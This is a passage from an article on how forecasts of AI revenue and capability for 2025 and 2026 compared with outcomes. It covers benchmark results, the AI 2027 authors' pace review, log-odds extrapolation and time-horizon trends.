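A simple extrapolation would have done better than any of these forecasts for 2026, but only if it used the latest year's growth rate. OpenAI and Anthropic started 2026 with $30 billion between them, and repeating the previous year's 4.7-fold growth gives $141 billion. Starting from $6.5 billion at the beginning of 2025 and repeating 2024's 3.1-fold growth twice gives only $62 billion. The previous year's growth rate was an excellent guide to 2026 but a bad one to 2025, and there was no way to tell from the trend alone when it would be reliable.

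### The record on capability

The people in the AI Digest survey who were so wrong about revenue did well on benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
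| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI thinks forecasters predicted Cybench results poorly partly because some reasoned from how hard the test looked and ignored the existing trend. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate in their benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later.

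Cotra came third out of the 421. She wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. This contrasts with the common opinion that models do very well on tests but disappoint customers.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write *AI 2027*, found that its measurable predictions for 2025 had come true at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, changes expected in 12 months would take about 18. Models scored 74.5 per cent on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025, while the scenario predicted 85 per cent. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75 per cent.

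Forecasts made since then have instead been too low. In August 2025 Todd predicted a score of 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more optimistic than most of the panel he had joined. The best score reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and experts did somewhat better. But heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

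Todd attributes part of his error to misreading percentages. On a test like this, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. Forecasters usually allow for this by extrapolating the log-odds of a right answer instead of the score. FrontierMath scores rose from 24 to about 41 per cent during 2025, and an equal rise in log-odds during 2026 would give 60 per cent at the end of the year. But the 24 per cent came from OpenAI's o3, announced in the last days of 2024, and the best score before it was 2 per cent. Starting from 2 per cent, the same method gives 96 per cent. Either answer beats 32 per cent, but a forecaster would have had to choose between them based on a single model's result.

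Forecasters of time horizons also had to choose which trend to believe. Most of the panel expected models to complete three-hour tasks with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, and models did so in April. GPT-5, released in August 2025, could manage tasks of about 25 minutes at that success rate. From there, the horizon would reach about two hours by December 2026 if it doubled every seven months, as in METR's long-run trend, and nearly seven hours if it doubled every four months, the more recent pace. The panel's forecast was a compromise between the two. Todd says he often compromised in the same way in early 2025 because he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. His own forecast of six hours now looks about right.

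The biggest surprise came in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important problems.

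Forecasts based on spending could not have predicted this. *AI in 2030* predicts abilities by extrapolating trends on benchmarks where models have already begun to improve, and Epoch AI acknowledged that this method leaves out tasks where they have not. It gave the example of a task on which more compute had not yet brought much improvement, to "autonomously prove a new substantive mathematical theorem".
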